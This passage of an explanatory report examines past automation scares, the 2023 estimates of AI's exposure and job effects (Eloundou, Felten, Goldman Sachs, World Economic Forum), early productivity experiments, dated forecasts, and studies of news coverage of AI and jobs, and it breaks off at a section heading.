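European evidence from the same period also shows no general decline. Economic Policy's *Reports of artificial intelligence ending human labour may be greatly exaggerated* summarises a study of 16 countries from 2011 to 2019 by Stefania Albanesi and colleagues. Between 23 and 29 per cent of employment was in occupations highly exposed to AI, and the more exposed occupations tended to increase their share of employment, especially those with younger and more skilled workers. The effect on wages was neutral to slightly negative. Exposed occupations mostly employed highly skilled people, whose share might have grown anyway, so the study is better evidence against large job losses than evidence that AI created jobs. The study also predates generative AI, covering image recognition and fraud detection, and the researchers warn that most of the effects are still to come.

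### Telephone operators

In 1920 telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard, until the telephone company AT&T began installing mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves. AT&T converted cities at different times, so Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, could compare 261 smaller cities that switched to dialling by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not.

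After a city switched to dial telephone service, the number of young women working as telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent. The lost jobs made up about 2 per cent of young women's employment there. Because turnover among operators was high, the change may have closed an entry-level job to 10 to 15 per cent of women in the most affected cohorts.

Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow the women who already had these jobs from one census to the next, since many had married and changed their names. They compared each operator with similar working women from the same neighbourhood. Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those elsewhere. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Among women who still had jobs, former operators in these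 cities were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. A government survey published in 1933 traced 78 displaced operators after a year and found that 18 were back with the telephone company, 33 had found work in other industries, and 27 had done neither.

Young women who reached working age after the switch fared much better. Their employment rate did not fall, because more of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses. The youngest more often took restaurant work, which paid less than operating a switchboard. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in young women's wages, though they could not rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction. Much of the new secretarial work was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which fits the reinstatement effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. The recovery was weaker in manufacturing cities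 and where the Depression had reduced demand.

### Bank tellers

Economists often cite bank tellers as an occupation that survived automation. Cash machines spread across the United States from the 1970s, yet the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010 (Autor 2015, *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*). The machines cut the number of tellers in an average branch by more than a third between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper to run, and the number of urban branches rose by over 40 per cent, partly because of deregulation. Tellers also spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

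The number of tellers then fell by more than a third, to roughly 350,000 in the early 2020s. Customers had begun to bank online and by phone, and banks closed branches. Cash machines had automated a task inside the branch, whereas online banking removed much of the reason to visit one. In 2010, the original fear would still have looked like a false alarm. A teller who started work in 1980 could have retired before the decline began, unlike one who started in 2005.

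### Radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. According to Inside Story, he added that it might take ten. Joshua Gans, an economist who attended, distinguishes Hinton's prediction about the software from his advice about training. Hinton clarified in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis.

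The prediction was partly right. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (2025) reports that by 2017 a model called CheXNet could detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But such models often do worse in practice, and their performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals.

The advice was wrong. The United States had about 10 per cent more active radiologists in 2026 than a decade earlier, according to an economist interviewed for *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Recruiters had 7,469 open postings that May. Average pay in 2025 was $571,000, according to one survey. Mousa's lower figure of $520,000 was still 48 per cent more than in 2015. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that the Bureau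 of Labor Statistics expects employment in the field to grow by 5 per cent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations.

Part of the explanation is that radiologists do more than read images. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that reading images took up 36 per cent of staff radiologists' time. Demand also grew. Radiologists read scans faster after hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, but doctors ordered more of them, and imaging per patient rose by 60 per cent between 2000 and 2008.

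Law and insurance also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. These rules could change, however. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says that AI could already replace many radiologists, a claim that AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* disputes. In September 2026, WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* covered new "AI-native" practices that claim to make radiologists more efficient. If demand for scans stops growing, that efficiency could reduce hiring. This had not happened by November 2026, when *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis* (Siddiqui, 2026) still described a shortage.

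### The argument from past false alarms

Many people who doubt the alarm about AI appeal to this record. *A Brief History of Our Allegedly Doomed Technological Future*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, presents warnings from 1927 to 1984 as if they were new and then reveals their dates. The R Street Institute, which campaigns against heavy regulation of technology, adds some recent predictions that failed. In 2015 the research firm Gartner predicted that automation would eliminate a third of all jobs within a decade. In 2016 the AI expert Ethan Mollick bet that robots would take half the jobs in American warehouses within ten years. That would have left about 450,000 jobs, but there are now about 1.8 million.

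The argument runs as follows:

1. Past alarms about machines and mass unemployment were wrong in aggregate.
2. AI resembles past technologies in the relevant way.
3. So the alarm about AI is probably wrong.

Even if both premises are true, "probably" should express only fairly modest confidence. If something has happened *s* times in *n* similar cases, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that it will happen next time as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For four large alarms and no case of permanent mass unemployment, this is (0 + 1)/(4 + 2), or about 17 per cent. Counting smaller alarms would lower the figure, but many of them repeated the same fear about the same machines. The rule also applies only if the next case is similar to the earlier ones, which is the second premise.

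Critics of that premise point to the range of work AI could do. Automatic telephone switching did not replace typists, so young women who could no longer become operators became typists instead. Software that can answer calls, write letters and keep accounts could shrink several of these occupations at once, leaving displaced workers with fewer other jobs to move into. Feigenbaum and Gross acknowledge that telephone switching directly affected a smaller share of employment than AI might. They still think their results are relevant, because switching only replaced labour, and did so abruptly, while AI may also help people do their jobs.

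Defenders reply that steam and electricity were broad technologies too, and that people have often called their own era unprecedented. ITIF quotes the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who wrote in 1984 that the pace of technical change was accelerating. This history is a good reason to distrust claims of novelty, but the latest one could still be true, and some of the change is observable. Wu (2026) notes in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* that earlier inventions mostly expanded what radiologists could see, whereas AI can begin to interpret the images. Creative and social work, which Frey and Osborne thought would hold automation back, is also less secure than it looked in 2013.

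The defenders' best answer is that a machine's ability to do a job is not enough to replace the workers. Radiology had capable software for most of a decade and still hired more people. But radiologists had legal protection and demand for their work was rising, while few copywriters or illustrators need a licence. Mousa also points out that conditions differ between industries, citing content moderation, where machines make 94 per cent of decisions at Facebook and 98 per cent at Instagram.

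When employers adopt a technology slowly, the workforce can adjust largely through retirement and changes in hiring. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how slowly AT&T automated its telephone exchanges. Inventors had developed mechanical switching by the 1880s, but AT&T began to automate only in the late 1910s, and the whole process took nearly a century. Generative AI reached a mass public within months, but organisations may take much longer to reorganise work around it. In radiology, only 48 per cent of practitioners used AI at all, according to one 2024 estimate. If employers move faster this time, more of the loss will fall on people already in the job, the group that suffered most when telephone exchanges were automated.

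The first premise is true, but it doesn't show how the losses were shared. Frey accepts that automation enriches society in the long run, yet in *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, he calls today's anxiety "entirely justified". He cites New York's lamplighters, who lost their trade to electric light, and an estimate by Acemoglu and Restrepo that each industrial robot replaced about 3.3 American jobs and reduced wages. The histories of the handloom weavers and the older telephone operators support his view. Total employment recovered in both cases, but largely through work that other people did. The argument from false alarms can therefore reassure someone who fears mass unemployment, but it offers little reassurance to an illustrator who fears for their own income, which depends on what happens to illustrators.

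ITIF does not deny such losses. It quotes the economist David Wells, who wrote in 1888 that displaced workers deserved relief but that the eventual benefit to humanity was immense. It favours better retraining over limits on technology. Frey also wants to help workers adjust, through measures such as wage insurance, and does not propose stopping automation. The two sides disagree more about whether it is fair to say, as ITIF does, that "labor markets have always adapted" when many of the original workers did not recover.

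False alarms can also do damage. R Street warns that governments may adopt costly policies for a shock that never comes. The Texas radiologist Tonie Reincke worries that talk of AI replacing radiologists will discourage students and worsen the shortage. A student who took Hinton's advice in 2016 would have given up one of the best-paid specialties in American medicine, and hospitals would have had one fewer radiologist to hire.

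## What was predicted for jobs in 2022 and 2023

Hinton gave his prediction about radiology software a deadline, so people could later check it. Most research on generative AI and jobs in the months after ChatGPT's release set no deadline. Economists mainly estimated how exposed each occupation was to AI. In the spring of 2023, Goldman Sachs also published a figure of 300 million jobs, and the World Economic Forum published one of 83 million. Many people mistook both figures for counts of the workers AI would replace.

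### How *GPTs are GPTs* scored exposure

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known exposure scores. In the title, the first "GPTs" means "generative pre-trained transformers", the type of model behind ChatGPT, and the second means "general-purpose technologies", such as the steam engine. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, which sells such models.

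They started from 19,265 tasks in O\*NET, the database that Frey and Osborne had used. For each task they asked whether a large language model, software that produces text and code, could cut the time a person needs by at least half without lowering the quality. They then gave the task one of three labels:

- **No exposure (E0):** the model would not halve the time, as with repairing faulty products by hand.
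- **Direct exposure (E1):** a chatbot such as ChatGPT would halve the time on its own, as with translating a text.
- **Exposure with tools (E2):** the chatbot alone would not be enough, but software built on the model would be, as with searching a company's own records. Image generators also belong here.

An occupation's main score counts direct exposure fully and exposure with tools at half, because the tools need further investment. Take an invented events officer at a museum who has ten tasks. Four are directly exposed, such as writing invitations, and four are exposed with tools, such as making posters. The other two, setting out chairs and greeting guests, are not exposed. The score is

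(4 + 0.5 × 4) / 10 = 0.6

With direct exposure alone it would be 0.4, and with tools counted fully it would be 0.8.

The share of the officer's work that AI would remove can differ from the score of 0.6. If each task takes four hours of a 40-hour week, halving the time for the four directly exposed tasks saves eight hours. Halving the time for the four tool-dependent tasks saves another eight, once somebody has built the tools. The officer would still have 24 hours of work, or less if AI saved more than half the time on some tasks.

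The main results were that about 80 per cent of American workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19 per cent were in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure depends heavily on the weight given to the tools.

| What counts as exposure | Average share of tasks exposed | Workers with at least half their tasks exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot alone | 15% | 3% |
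| Tools counted at half | 31% | 19% |
| Tools counted fully | 47% | 49% |

Writers and translators both scored about 82 per cent on the main measure, close to the top. Thirty-four occupations had no exposed tasks, including dishwashers and stonemasons. Better-paid occupations generally scored higher. This partly reversed the pattern predicted in 2013. After allowing for other measures, Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations Frey and Osborne had thought easy to automate tended to score slightly lower.

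The exposure labels were rough. The researchers and people who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models produced one set, and GPT-4 produced another. On the main measure, the two sets agreed about two-thirds of the time. Few of the human raters had firsthand knowledge of the occupations, and they placed animal scientists among the five most exposed. Barbers also scored fairly high, because the method ignored how important each task was to the job.

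Eloundou and colleagues said that their scores did not separate AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one, and that they did not predict when firms would adopt the software. A high score did not necessarily mean that AI could fully automate an occupation's tasks. They also doubted whether a list of tasks captures everything a job requires, and acknowledged that their analysis would be largely invalid if it does not.

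The scores have since predicted AI use fairly well. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues surveyed about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026 for *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (2026). Where an occupational group's score was 10 percentage points higher, the share of its workers who used generative AI was about 5.5 points higher. Managers used it more than their scores implied, and office staff used it less. The scores predicted job losses much less well, since Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant change in vacancies or layoffs in the more exposed occupations.

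Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers and policymakers still rely on these 2023 scores, although the scores' limitations have grown. The raters had to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words and knew nothing from the past year. AI passed both limits long ago, so the scores probably understate what it could do by 2026.

### A rival ranking based on abilities

Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, published a different ranking in the same month. They rated human abilities instead of tasks. O\*NET describes every occupation by 52 abilities, such as oral expression and a steady hand, and members of the public had judged how closely each ability was related to language modelling. An occupation's exposure is the weighted average

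sum of (*A* × *L* × *I*) / sum of (*L* × *I*)

where *A* is an ability's relatedness to language modelling, *L* is how much of the ability the occupation needs, and *I* is how important it is there. Suppose that a job uses only two abilities. Oral expression has a relatedness of 0.9 and a combined weight (*L* × *I*) of 3, and a steady hand has a relatedness of 0.1 and a weight of 1. The job's exposure is (2.7 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.7.

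Telemarketers ranked first, and 14 of the top 20 occupations were university and college teaching jobs, in subjects from English literature to library science. No writers or translators appeared in the top 20. Lecturers rank high because their work depends on language, regardless of whether a chatbot could teach a seminar.

Felten and colleagues chose the word "exposure" because it was neutral. A telemarketer's score is the same whether software suggests better answers during a call or makes the call itself. The ranking correlated almost perfectly (0.979) with their older index for AI in general, which covered image recognition and video games as well, so it added little information about language models in particular. The two research teams agreed that well-paid office work was more exposed than manual work, but a writer would have drawn different conclusions from each about how worried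 to be.

### The arithmetic behind 300 million jobs

On 26 March 2023 Goldman Sachs published *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues. They reached their global figure in five steps:

1. Of the 39 types of work activity in O\*NET, they judged that generative AI could automate 13, including processing information, scheduling and administration.
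2. They assumed that AI could manage these activities up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty. It could work out the interest cost of financing a new building (level 4), but could not analyse the cost of medical care at every American hospital (level 6).
3. They estimated the share of each occupation's workload that AI could replace, and assumed that it could not automate jobs done largely outdoors or by physical labour.
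4. They weighted the occupations by number of workers, which gave about a quarter of all work in the United States and the euro area.
5. They extended this to the rest of the world, adjusting for each country's mix of industries and assuming no effect on farming in emerging economies. The result was 18 per cent of work worldwide, which they called "the equivalent of 300mn full-time jobs".

They did not state the total number of jobs used in their calculation. If 300 million is 18 per cent of that total, it is about 1.67 billion. More than 3 billion people work worldwide, so the calculation presumably left many of them out.

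The word "equivalent" matters more than the missing total, because the 300 million is a sum of fractions of jobs. If four clerks each spend a quarter of the week on tasks that AI can do, those tasks count as one full-time job, even though AI could not do the whole job of any of the four.

Hatzius and colleagues separately estimated how many American workers AI might replace. For illustration, they assumed that AI would probably replace workers in jobs where at least half the workload was exposed, and would help those in jobs where 10 to 49 per cent was exposed. On that basis, AI would replace 7 per cent of workers, help 63 per cent and leave 30 per cent unaffected. They expected most of the displaced workers to find new jobs that were only slightly less productive.

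Their estimates of exposure for creative and technical work were only slightly above the average of 25 per cent. Exposure was 26 per cent in the arts, design and media and 29 per cent in computing and mathematics, compared with 46 per cent in office and administrative work and 44 per cent in law. One reason is probably that the 13 activities chosen covered the handling of information, and none covered creative work such as drawing or composing.

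The estimate had no calendar date either. Hatzius and colleagues assumed that the effects would unfold over ten years, beginning when about half of businesses had adopted the technology. Adoption of electric motors and personal computers had taken around 20 years to reach that level. They considered the effects too uncertain to include in the bank's main economic forecasts.

### The World Economic Forum's forecast to 2027

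For *The Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023), the World Economic Forum asked 803 companies what they expected to happen to jobs between 2023 and 2027. It applied their answers to a set of 673 million employees around the world and projected that 83 million of those employees' jobs would be lost and 69 million new ones created, a net loss of 14 million, or 2 per cent. The gains and losses together came to 152 million, or 23 per cent of the 673 million, which the Forum called labour-market "churn".

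The companies employed 11.3 million people, and the Forum applied their expectations to a workforce nearly sixty times as large. Their forecasts also covered causes other than AI. According to the press release in eTrade for all's *Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023), the move to a greener economy and the relocation of supply chains were among the main sources of new jobs, while inflation, slow growth and shortages were the greatest threats.

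### How "exposed" became "lost"

Hatzius and colleagues at Goldman wrote that generative AI "could expose" the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. Banks (2023) misreported this within nine days, in a social media thread on 4 April 2023 that began: "They predict 300 million jobs will be lost to automation." The Goldman figure combined fractions of jobs and described what could happen, but Banks presented it as a prediction that whole jobs would be lost. The same thread correctly repeated that two-thirds of jobs were exposed to *some* automation, so a careful reader could have noticed the error.

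Journalists altered the Forum's forecast even faster. On the day of its release, Bhowmick (2023) wrote in *83 million jobs will vanish by 2027* that almost a quarter of today's jobs would be "wiped off" by 2027. The Forum's figure of 23 per cent included the 69 million *new* jobs, so Bhowmick counted job creation as job loss. The next day, the headline *Artificial intelligence revolution to displace 83m jobs by 2027* (Malinga, 2023) attributed the entire loss to AI.

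These three examples show how the errors happened, but not how common they were. The errors still affect how the forecasts should be judged. Someone who feared in 2023 that AI would eliminate 300 million jobs was repeating a claim Goldman's economists had not made, so the survival of those jobs does not show that the economists were wrong.

### The experiments that made the forecasts plausible

Exposure scores were judgements about what AI might do. Two early experiments measured what it did, and both found large effects.

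The first experiment took place before ChatGPT existed. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. In May and June 2022 they hired 95 freelance programmers and gave 45 of them access to it. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript, and those who finished faster earned more, from $20 up to $160. Among those who finished, programmers with Copilot took 71 minutes on average, 55.8 per cent less than the 161 minutes the others took.

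With so few participants, the true saving could plausibly have been anywhere from 21 to 89 per cent. The test was a single, self-contained exercise, and Peng and colleagues assessed the quality of the code only by whether it passed twelve automatic checks. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary that sells Copilot. Most later experiments have also found savings, but *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents (2026)* notes a few that found no significant difference or that programmers spent considerable time checking the AI's output.

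The second experiment, reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, was about writing. In January and February 2023, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, two short assignments, such as a press release or a delicate email. Half could use ChatGPT for the second one. That group took about 40 per cent less time than the other (17 minutes instead of 27), and experienced professionals who did not know who had used ChatGPT rated that group's work 18 per cent higher.

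The weaker writers improved most, and the gap between weak and strong writers shrank by more than half. A third of those with access to ChatGPT said they had handed in its first answer unchanged. Others edited it, usually for only a few minutes, and their editing did not raise their marks.

Noy and Zhang thought the effects would be somewhat smaller in ordinary work. They had chosen generic assignments that needed neither precise facts nor knowledge of a particular company, and about a third of the participants who were not using ChatGPT at work later said it was not useful there. *GPTs are GPTs* required a saving of at least half to count as exposure, so a saving of 40 per cent would not qualify. But a fifth of the ChatGPT group chose not to use it, so the saving for those who did was probably larger.

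Participants who had used ChatGPT in the experiment became more worried than the others that AI would replace workers in their occupation, and also more excited about AI. Two weeks later both differences had disappeared. These feelings may have worn off, or the other participants may have caught up as ChatGPT became famous.

### Why faster tasks do not settle employment

When the journal *Science* published the writing experiment in July 2023, Noy told MIT News that generative AI was certain to have "a big effect on white collar work". Whether that meant more jobs or fewer depended partly on how much more work customers ordered, as in the print-shop example. If AI cuts the time a task takes by a share *s*, customers must order *s* / (1 − *s*) more of that work to keep total working hours the same. The 40 per cent saving in the writing experiment would require 0.4 / 0.6, or 67 per cent, more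 writing, and the 55.8 per cent saving in the Copilot trial would require 126 per cent more code.

These figures assume that AI speeds up the whole job. A copywriter who spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week drafting and the rest with clients would save only eight hours, and 25 per cent more orders would bring the week back to 40 hours.

Noy and Zhang thought that if programming became cheap, demand for it might grow so much that more programmers would have work. They were less sure that companies would want much more advertising. Customers might even value a written message less once they knew nobody had spent time on it.

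Employment also depends on what skills people need to work with the software. An advertising firm might need only one senior manager to direct ChatGPT, or it might need ten juniors to write its instructions and correct its drafts. Expert programmers' pay could rise if only they can check the code it writes, but if people with basic training can check it, many more could compete for the work, and pay could fall even as output grew.

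Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that more than 70 per cent of the experimental studies in their review used simple, well-defined tasks. Much professional work is less clearly defined and depends more on colleagues, so the early experiments were stronger evidence that AI could do parts of a job than that employers could manage without the worker.

### Forecasts with deadlines

None of the 2023 studies described above gave a date by which programmers, writers or artists would lose their work. Eloundou and colleagues suggested that AI might first make jobs more precarious, for example by turning employed writers into freelancers, before fully automating them. That suggestion and Noy and Zhang's remarks about programming and advertising are specific enough to compare with later records, but neither can be judged on whether it came true on time.

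Some broader forecasts do have dates. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes most of those in the table, and the table adds the Forum's.

| Who made the forecast | Forecast | Deadline | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, May 2023 | 83 million jobs lost and 69 million created, from all causes | 2027 | Not yet due |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent | One to five years, so May 2026 to May 2030 | The early date has passed without such a rise |
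| McKinsey Global Institute, reported October 2026 | 6 to 16 million American workers may need to change occupation | 2035 | Not yet due |
| Goldman Sachs, November 2026 | Few layoffs and little hiring for one more year, then larger effects from AI | End of 2027 for the first part | Not yet due |

Amodei's forecast is the boldest, and the evidence so far is against its faster version. In November 2026 Goldman's economists described the American labour market as a soft form of "full employment", with little hiring but few layoffs. The political writer Richard Hanania argued that month that you have to "try really hard" to see any movement towards Amodei's numbers. But the forecast runs to 2030, and Amodei said "could", so low unemployment in 2026 does not refute it.

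Amodei has also changed his emphasis. By May 2026, Lichtenberg recounts, he was citing the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something overall when technology makes its use more efficient. If AI does 90 per cent of a job, he said, "everyone does the 10% of the job". Employment would hold up in this way only if customers wanted ten times as much of the work, which is conceivable for software but hard to imagine for payroll administration. Hartley and colleagues cite a 2026 text by Amodei among the recent warnings of displacement, so the remark may not have been a retraction.

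Goldman's estimate has changed much less. In October 2026 Joseph Briggs, who had also worked on the 2023 calculation, estimated that the transition to AI could displace up to 9 per cent of workers. The 2023 figure for the United States was 7 per cent. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the new one is an upper limit, but both are far below the quarter of work that Goldman had called exposed.

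Whether 9 per cent would be a crisis depends on how fast the displacement happened. American employers lay off about 1 per cent of their workers every month, or roughly 12 per cent a year. Spread evenly over ten years, the displacement would add 0.9 percentage points a year, less than a tenth of normal layoffs. If much of it happened within a year or two, it would resemble a severe recession.

Briggs expects it to be uneven. He found that automation does limited harm to workers while the economy is healthy, and more when it slows. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell during each of the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. Two of his colleagues warned in October 2025 that the full effects of AI might not become apparent until a recession.

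This is a reasonable argument from history, but it makes the forecast hard to test. Goldman's economists would expect few layoffs in good years, but there would also be few if AI were never going to displace many people. Higher unemployment in a recession would not be enough to settle the question, as the argument over machines in the 1930s showed. Economists would have to find out whether occupations exposed to AI lost more jobs than others that usually lose as many in a recession, and whether those jobs came back.

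## News coverage of generative AI after ChatGPT

Several research teams have classified thousands of articles from the months around ChatGPT's release, which gives a fuller picture of the coverage than a few exaggerated headlines. Two of the teams explicitly asked whether there was a moral panic. Of the five criteria for a moral panic, news coverage is most relevant to concern, hostility and volatility. Coverage of AI surged, and more of it mentioned danger, but only a small part was about jobs.

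### The surge in stories

*An Alien in the Newsroom* (Sanguinetti and Palomo, 2024) covers 1,682 headlines about AI from one national and one regional newspaper in each of five countries: Britain, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. The ten papers published 273 of them in the six months before ChatGPT's release and 1,409 in the six months after. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reports a similar rise on 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, from an average of 132 articles a month to 842.

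Both studies stop at the end of May 2023, when coverage was still growing, so they cannot show whether interest faded. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period, analysing 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that eleven Dutch news organisations published between January and October 2023. Attention rose at first and then gradually fell. This fits the volatility of a moral panic, but also the ordinary loss of interest in a product that is no longer new.

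### Whether the tone became more negative

Dubèl and colleagues used software to label every sentence that mentioned ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative. An article's score was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones. The scores showed no trend over the ten months, and the share of negative sentences fell slightly. However, the data begin a month after ChatGPT's release, so they would not show any change of tone that the release itself caused.

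The two studies that compared coverage before and after the release found a change. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones throughout Sanguinetti and Palomo's sample, but positive sentiment fell by 26 per cent after the release and negative sentiment rose by 59 per cent. Ryazanov and colleagues searched sentences about AI for language about danger, such as risks, attacks and warnings. The share of articles with at least one such sentence rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, and warnings became about three times as common relative to other content.

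*Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) covers the largest collection, 24,827 English-language articles published by 703 outlets between January 2018 and November 2023. Its classifier rated 66 per cent of them neutral and 28 per cent positive, leaving about 6 per cent negative. But the collection included company press releases, which are seldom negative, and 1,921 items came from the distributor PR Newswire alone. The classifier was also trained on social media posts rather than news, and was right about 74 per cent of the time on a standard test.

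Measures of tone are a poor guide to fear of job loss. "ChatGPT writes a press release in seconds" is a positive sentence about ChatGPT, but it could worry someone who writes press releases for a living.

The Dutch result may not apply everywhere either. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 12,924 English-language stories published since 2022 in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and found a "cautionary bias" in the North American ones. But a cautious tone is not necessarily alarmed. *Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American dailies, also describes their tone as cautious, in the sense that they wrote more about everyday uses and current effects than about speculative futures.

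### What the anxiety index measured

Sanguinetti and Palomo thought that the main problem was coverage that portrayed AI as an alien force outside human control, and that counting positive and negative headlines missed this. They therefore scored each headline from 0 to 10 for "AI anxiety", based on nine features of its wording. A headline scored higher if it made AI the grammatical subject, used a verb normally used of people, or referred to the future or to uncertainty. Pronouns and easy words, which are common in clickbait, also raised the score. Naming particular people, places or organisations lowered it.

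Fear of job loss could affect only one of the nine features. For that feature, an AI model answered four questions about each headline: whether it presented AI as dehumanising, able to escape control, able to make people obsolete and replace them, or dangerous in some other way. A headline about a robot uprising therefore counted as much as one about redundancies. An invented headline such as "AI will soon know what you want" would probably score higher than "Leeds publisher replaces 40 writers with software", because the second names a place, has a human employer as its subject and describes something that has already happened.

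The nine features also had low reliability, a measure of how far they reflect a single underlying quality. They scored 0.587 out of a maximum of 1, and researchers usually look for at least 0.7.

After ChatGPT's release the average score rose by 10.59 per cent. It fell by 6.82 per cent in the national papers and rose by 61.41 per cent in the regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that regional newsrooms with little experience of AI had rushed to cover it. The three papers whose output grew fastest were all regional, and their scores rose by 16 to 50 per cent.

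But the regional figure probably exaggerates the change. It is higher than the rise at any of the four regional papers whose individual results they discuss. The largest of those rises was 59.41 per cent, at Spain's *La Voz de Galicia*. The fifth paper, *Ouest-France*, published very few of the headlines. A change in the mix of papers would explain the discrepancy. *La Voz de Galicia* had the lowest anxiety score of all ten papers, and the published growth rates imply that it supplied about three-quarters of the regional headlines before ChatGPT but only a third afterwards. Meanwhile, the *Manchester Evening News*, which had the highest score, increased its output 27-fold. These shifts would have raised the regional average even if neither paper had changed how it wrote.

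### How much of the coverage was about jobs

Ryazanov and colleagues provide the best evidence on this. Two of them independently read 200 sentences that used the language of danger from before ChatGPT's release and 200 from after it, and marked those that presented AI as the source of the danger. The table gives both readers' counts.

| Threat from AI | Before ChatGPT (of 200) | After ChatGPT (of 200) |
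|---|---|---|
| Risks to jobs | 5 and 6 | 11 and 16 |
| Extinction or danger to humanity | 21 and 23 | 33 and 35 |
| Crime and cheating | 4 and 9 | 16 and 17 |
| Specific reported cases | 0 and 6 | 7 and 11 |
| Broad or unspecified danger | 26 and 32 | 56 and 61 |
| All threats from AI | 62 and 70 | 128 and 135 |

Sentences that presented AI as a threat roughly doubled, but jobs accounted for only 8 or 9 per cent of them before ChatGPT's release and 9 to 12 per cent after it. Most of the increase came from vague warnings, crime and fears for humanity. Since the number of articles also grew more than sixfold, regular news readers would still have seen many more warnings about jobs.

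These counts probably miss some of the alarm about work because they include only sentences containing a term such as "risk" or "warn". A plain statement that AI could do the work of 300 million people might not have been counted.

Xian and colleagues sorted whole articles by topic and put 1,925 of them, about 8 per cent, under labour and work. Some of these were about recruitment or about AI in newsrooms, so the share about job loss must have been lower. They counted 1,117 articles on creative work separately, including coverage of the 2023 strikes by Hollywood writers and actors.

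The study that most directly addresses panic over jobs is Sobiech-Buzała's *Will Chat GPT take our jobs?*, which examined Polish press articles and posts on X (formerly Twitter) from 2023. Sobiech-Buzała listed the most frequent words in each collection and then read the passages containing them. The press presented AI as both an opportunity and a threat for the job market, with less specialised workers most at risk. The posts were angrier. Several discussed the replacement of people in creative work, and users seemed pleased when ChatGPT made a mistake.

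Sobiech-Buzała concluded that the discussion showed "moderate unease", with some elements of a moral panic but too little exaggeration and blame to count as one. Writers did not accuse large companies or particular people of plotting to take over the world with AI, but a newspaper can blame a company for replacing its staff without making that accusation. The collections were also small. In the posts, the word for "work" appeared ten times and the word for "programmer" nine times. Sobiech-Buzała also judged the unease to be reasonable, but in 2023 there was hardly any data on actual job losses to check that judgement against.

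### Job-loss stories in 2025 and 2026

The counts of job-related coverage all end in 2023, well before Dario Amodei's warning of May 2025 about entry-level work. Later coverage has been criticised more than it has been measured. The Institute for Public Accuracy's *Unpacking the Narrative of AI Job Loss* summarises an article by Conor Smyth for the media watchdog FAIR. Smyth accuses *The Atlantic*, the *New York Times*, Axios and three American broadcasters of exaggerating AI's role in new graduates' difficulty finding work. He blames the Trump administration's policies for the fall in entry-level hiring. His list of outlets does not show how much of their coverage was exaggerated. Axios also published *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026), about research that found AI would not replace workers en masse.

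Truthdig's *About That 'AI Job Apocalypse'* notes that between 1.5 and 2 million Americans were laid off or fired in a typical month over the past 25 years. So even when employment is growing strongly, a reporter can easily find hundreds of people who have just lost their jobs, some of them in occupations that AI might affect. Their accounts may be true, but they don't show whether AI has increased the total number of layoffs and firings.

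For *AI & Jobs*, the advocacy group TechEquity read 28 of the publications that news and opinion articles cited most often. Thirteen reported or predicted significant job displacement, so fewer than half supported the most alarming headlines. TechEquity still rejects the word "panic" for workers' fears, which grew between 2025 and 2026, and calls them a rational response to uncertainty.

### Whether the news changed people's minds

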